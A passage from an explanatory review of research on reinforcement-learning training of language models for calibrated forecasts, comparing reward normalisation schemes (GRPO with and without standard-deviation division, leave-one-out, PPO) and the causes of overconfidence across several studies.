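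The result for Beta(8,8) is harder to attribute to chance, since its error was larger than in any of the six repeated runs. The shape of the score could plausibly explain the error. A small misreport reduces a forecaster's expected score less than a thousandth as much at a belief of 10% as at a belief of 50%. Fewer than three in ten of the events happened, so many of the right forecasts were low, where the score gave the model almost nothing to learn from. Turtel and colleagues also used the same training settings for every score, and Beta(8,8) might have done better with settings chosen for it.

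Turtel and colleagues did find one difference between the log and Brier rewards that persisted over repeated runs. Using a statistical model of forecasting errors, they estimate that the Brier-trained models used relevant information better, while the log-trained models' forecasts contained less random variation. They suggest that better use of information may matter most to someone who ranks or prioritises events, and lower random variation to someone who acts directly on individual forecasts.

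None of this study's runs included the division, so they can't show how much leaving it out improved calibration. The largest calibration error in the study was about a third of what Bereket and Leskovec found with standardisation on the gene questions, but the two studies used different models, questions and amounts of training.

### Agents that predict their own failure

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* also compares GRPO with leave-one-out and PPO, and its results at first appear to agree with those of Bereket and Leskovec. After each action, a model shopping on a simulated website stated how confident it was that the whole attempt would succeed. In two runs with leave-one-out, its confidence was higher at a step from a successful attempt than at a step from a failed one 80% and 88% of the time. With GRPO the figures were 61% and 68%. With PPO they were 50%, because the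 model never learned to write its confidence in a readable form.

The training in this comparison used recorded attempts, so all eight answers in a group shared one outcome, as forecasts of the same event do, and the tilt from standardisation could have appeared. Mean-centred GRPO should behave almost exactly like leave-one-out, because in a group of eight the two signals differ only by a factor of 7/8. A gap this large suggests that the runs differed in some other way, perhaps in standardisation or another software detail, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

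It is also a poor test of calibration, because the reward depended on whether confidence was higher in successful attempts than in failed ones, with a small bonus for avoiding extreme values. A model can rank its attempts perfectly while all its probabilities are far too high. When the study compared six rewards on the same task, even a model trained with an improper reward that encourages certainty ranked its attempts about as well as one trained with the Brier score.

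The study's live experiments provide more evidence about calibration. In these, the model attempted household tasks in a text-based simulation, and training mean-centred the rewards without dividing by their standard deviation. Four versions of a Brier-based reward cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while a control that rewarded only the correct format left it at 0.43. The agents succeeded about as often as before.

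This fits the theory, but the agents learned less than the drop in calibration error suggests. Only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. As the paper acknowledges, much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. There was no version with standardised rewards for comparison, and each reward had only one run.

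### Overconfidence with other causes

A model can become overconfident for reasons unrelated to standardisation, and removing the division won't fix that. The most common reason is probably a reward that ignores confidence. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), trained three sizes of Qwen3 on multiple-choice and content moderation questions, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to the word or letter that stated its decision.

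GRPO reduced the smallest model's calibration error on a commonsense quiz from 0.30 to 0.24. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute such improvements mostly to more correct answers, since the models' confidence was still nearly always close to 100%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct answers, cut the error to 0.07 but improved accuracy less.

They traced the problem to the models they had started with. They sampled 64 answers to each question from these models before training, and in at least 94% of the samples the model gave its decision a probability above 99%. The model had already reached its answer in its written reasoning, so the last step only copied it out. Reinforcement learning can make some of a model's answers more common, but these models gave hardly any cautious answers to reinforce.

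The reward in that study was the same for a right answer given with 60% confidence as for one given with 99%. GRPO did standardise the rewards, but without the division by the standard deviation, training would still not have rewarded caution. Yaldiz and colleagues instead changed the training to act directly on the probability of the decision, which cut the calibration error by up to 9 percentage points and kept the gains in accuracy.

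Rewarding correct answers does no harm if the reward also scores confidence properly. Ye and colleagues describe the reward used by OpenForecaster, a forecasting model that gives one answer and a confidence in it. A right answer with confidence u earns 2 − (1 − u)² and a wrong one loses u², leaving aside a penalty for bad formatting. The bonus for being right doesn't depend on u, so the model still does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The bonus only encourages it to choose the likeliest answer.

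Chance in the outcomes doesn't explain the overconfidence, even though the model trains on a single yes or no for each event rather than a probability. In Bereket and Leskovec's experiments, the methods without standardisation trained on the same outcomes and were well calibrated. Wrongly recorded outcomes would make the model too cautious, not overconfident. If a tenth of all outcomes were recorded backwards, an event with a true chance of 90% would appear to happen 82% of the time, and the model would learn that lower probability.

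Dividing by the standard deviation does cause trouble when the reward is noisy. On tasks such as writing, the reward often comes from another model's imperfect judgement. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) points out that when a group's answers are about equally good, most of the differences in their rewards are noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies it. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the model's answers, but it made little difference when rewards were rare and free of noise.

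A model can also seem certain because it has stopped varying its answers. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, a model chose among four options of different quality and earned a bonus when its answers differed. With two answers per prompt, mean-centred GRPO put all the probability on the best option, however large the bonus was. Anyone who judged the model's confidence by asking it several times would have thought it was sure. Mean-centring cancelled the bonus, as it cancelled the matching penalty in the survey experiment, so dropping the division by the standard deviation wouldn't help.

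To test whether the division causes overconfidence, a developer can train the same model on the same data with and without the division, as Bereket and Leskovec did. If both versions are equally overconfident, the developer should look at what the reward measures and at how confident the model was before training.

### What trained forecasters use now

Several published forecasting systems now train without standardised rewards. AlphaBet and the models trained by Turtel and colleagues subtract the mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation. According to Ye and colleagues, OpenForecaster and earlier work by Turtel's group had already dropped the division. Some of this practice comes from Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that removed the division for a different reason, namely that dividing gives too much weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

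Dropping standardisation hasn't always produced a good forecaster. When Ye and colleagues retrained OpenForecaster on GLM-4.5-Air, also without the division, its Brier score was worse than the untrained model's (0.765 against 0.731). They suggest that it did worse because it had trained on preselected articles and so searched less when it had to find its own. The scoring method may also have hurt its result, because the model named only one outcome and the scoring program divided the remaining probability equally among the others.

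Research on confidence more generally has also adopted this change. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models with a Brier reward and, citing Bereket and Leskovec, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The reason it gives is that standardisation can magnify small differences in reward and make the updates unstable or extreme.

But the formula in *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), another paper on how confident models should be, still divides by the standard deviation, as does FutureWorld, the system for training forecasting agents described earlier. We can't judge the harm from the formula alone, because the tilt mostly disappears when each answer has its own outcome. FutureWorld's agents forecast shared events, so the tilt doesn't disappear in this way for them.
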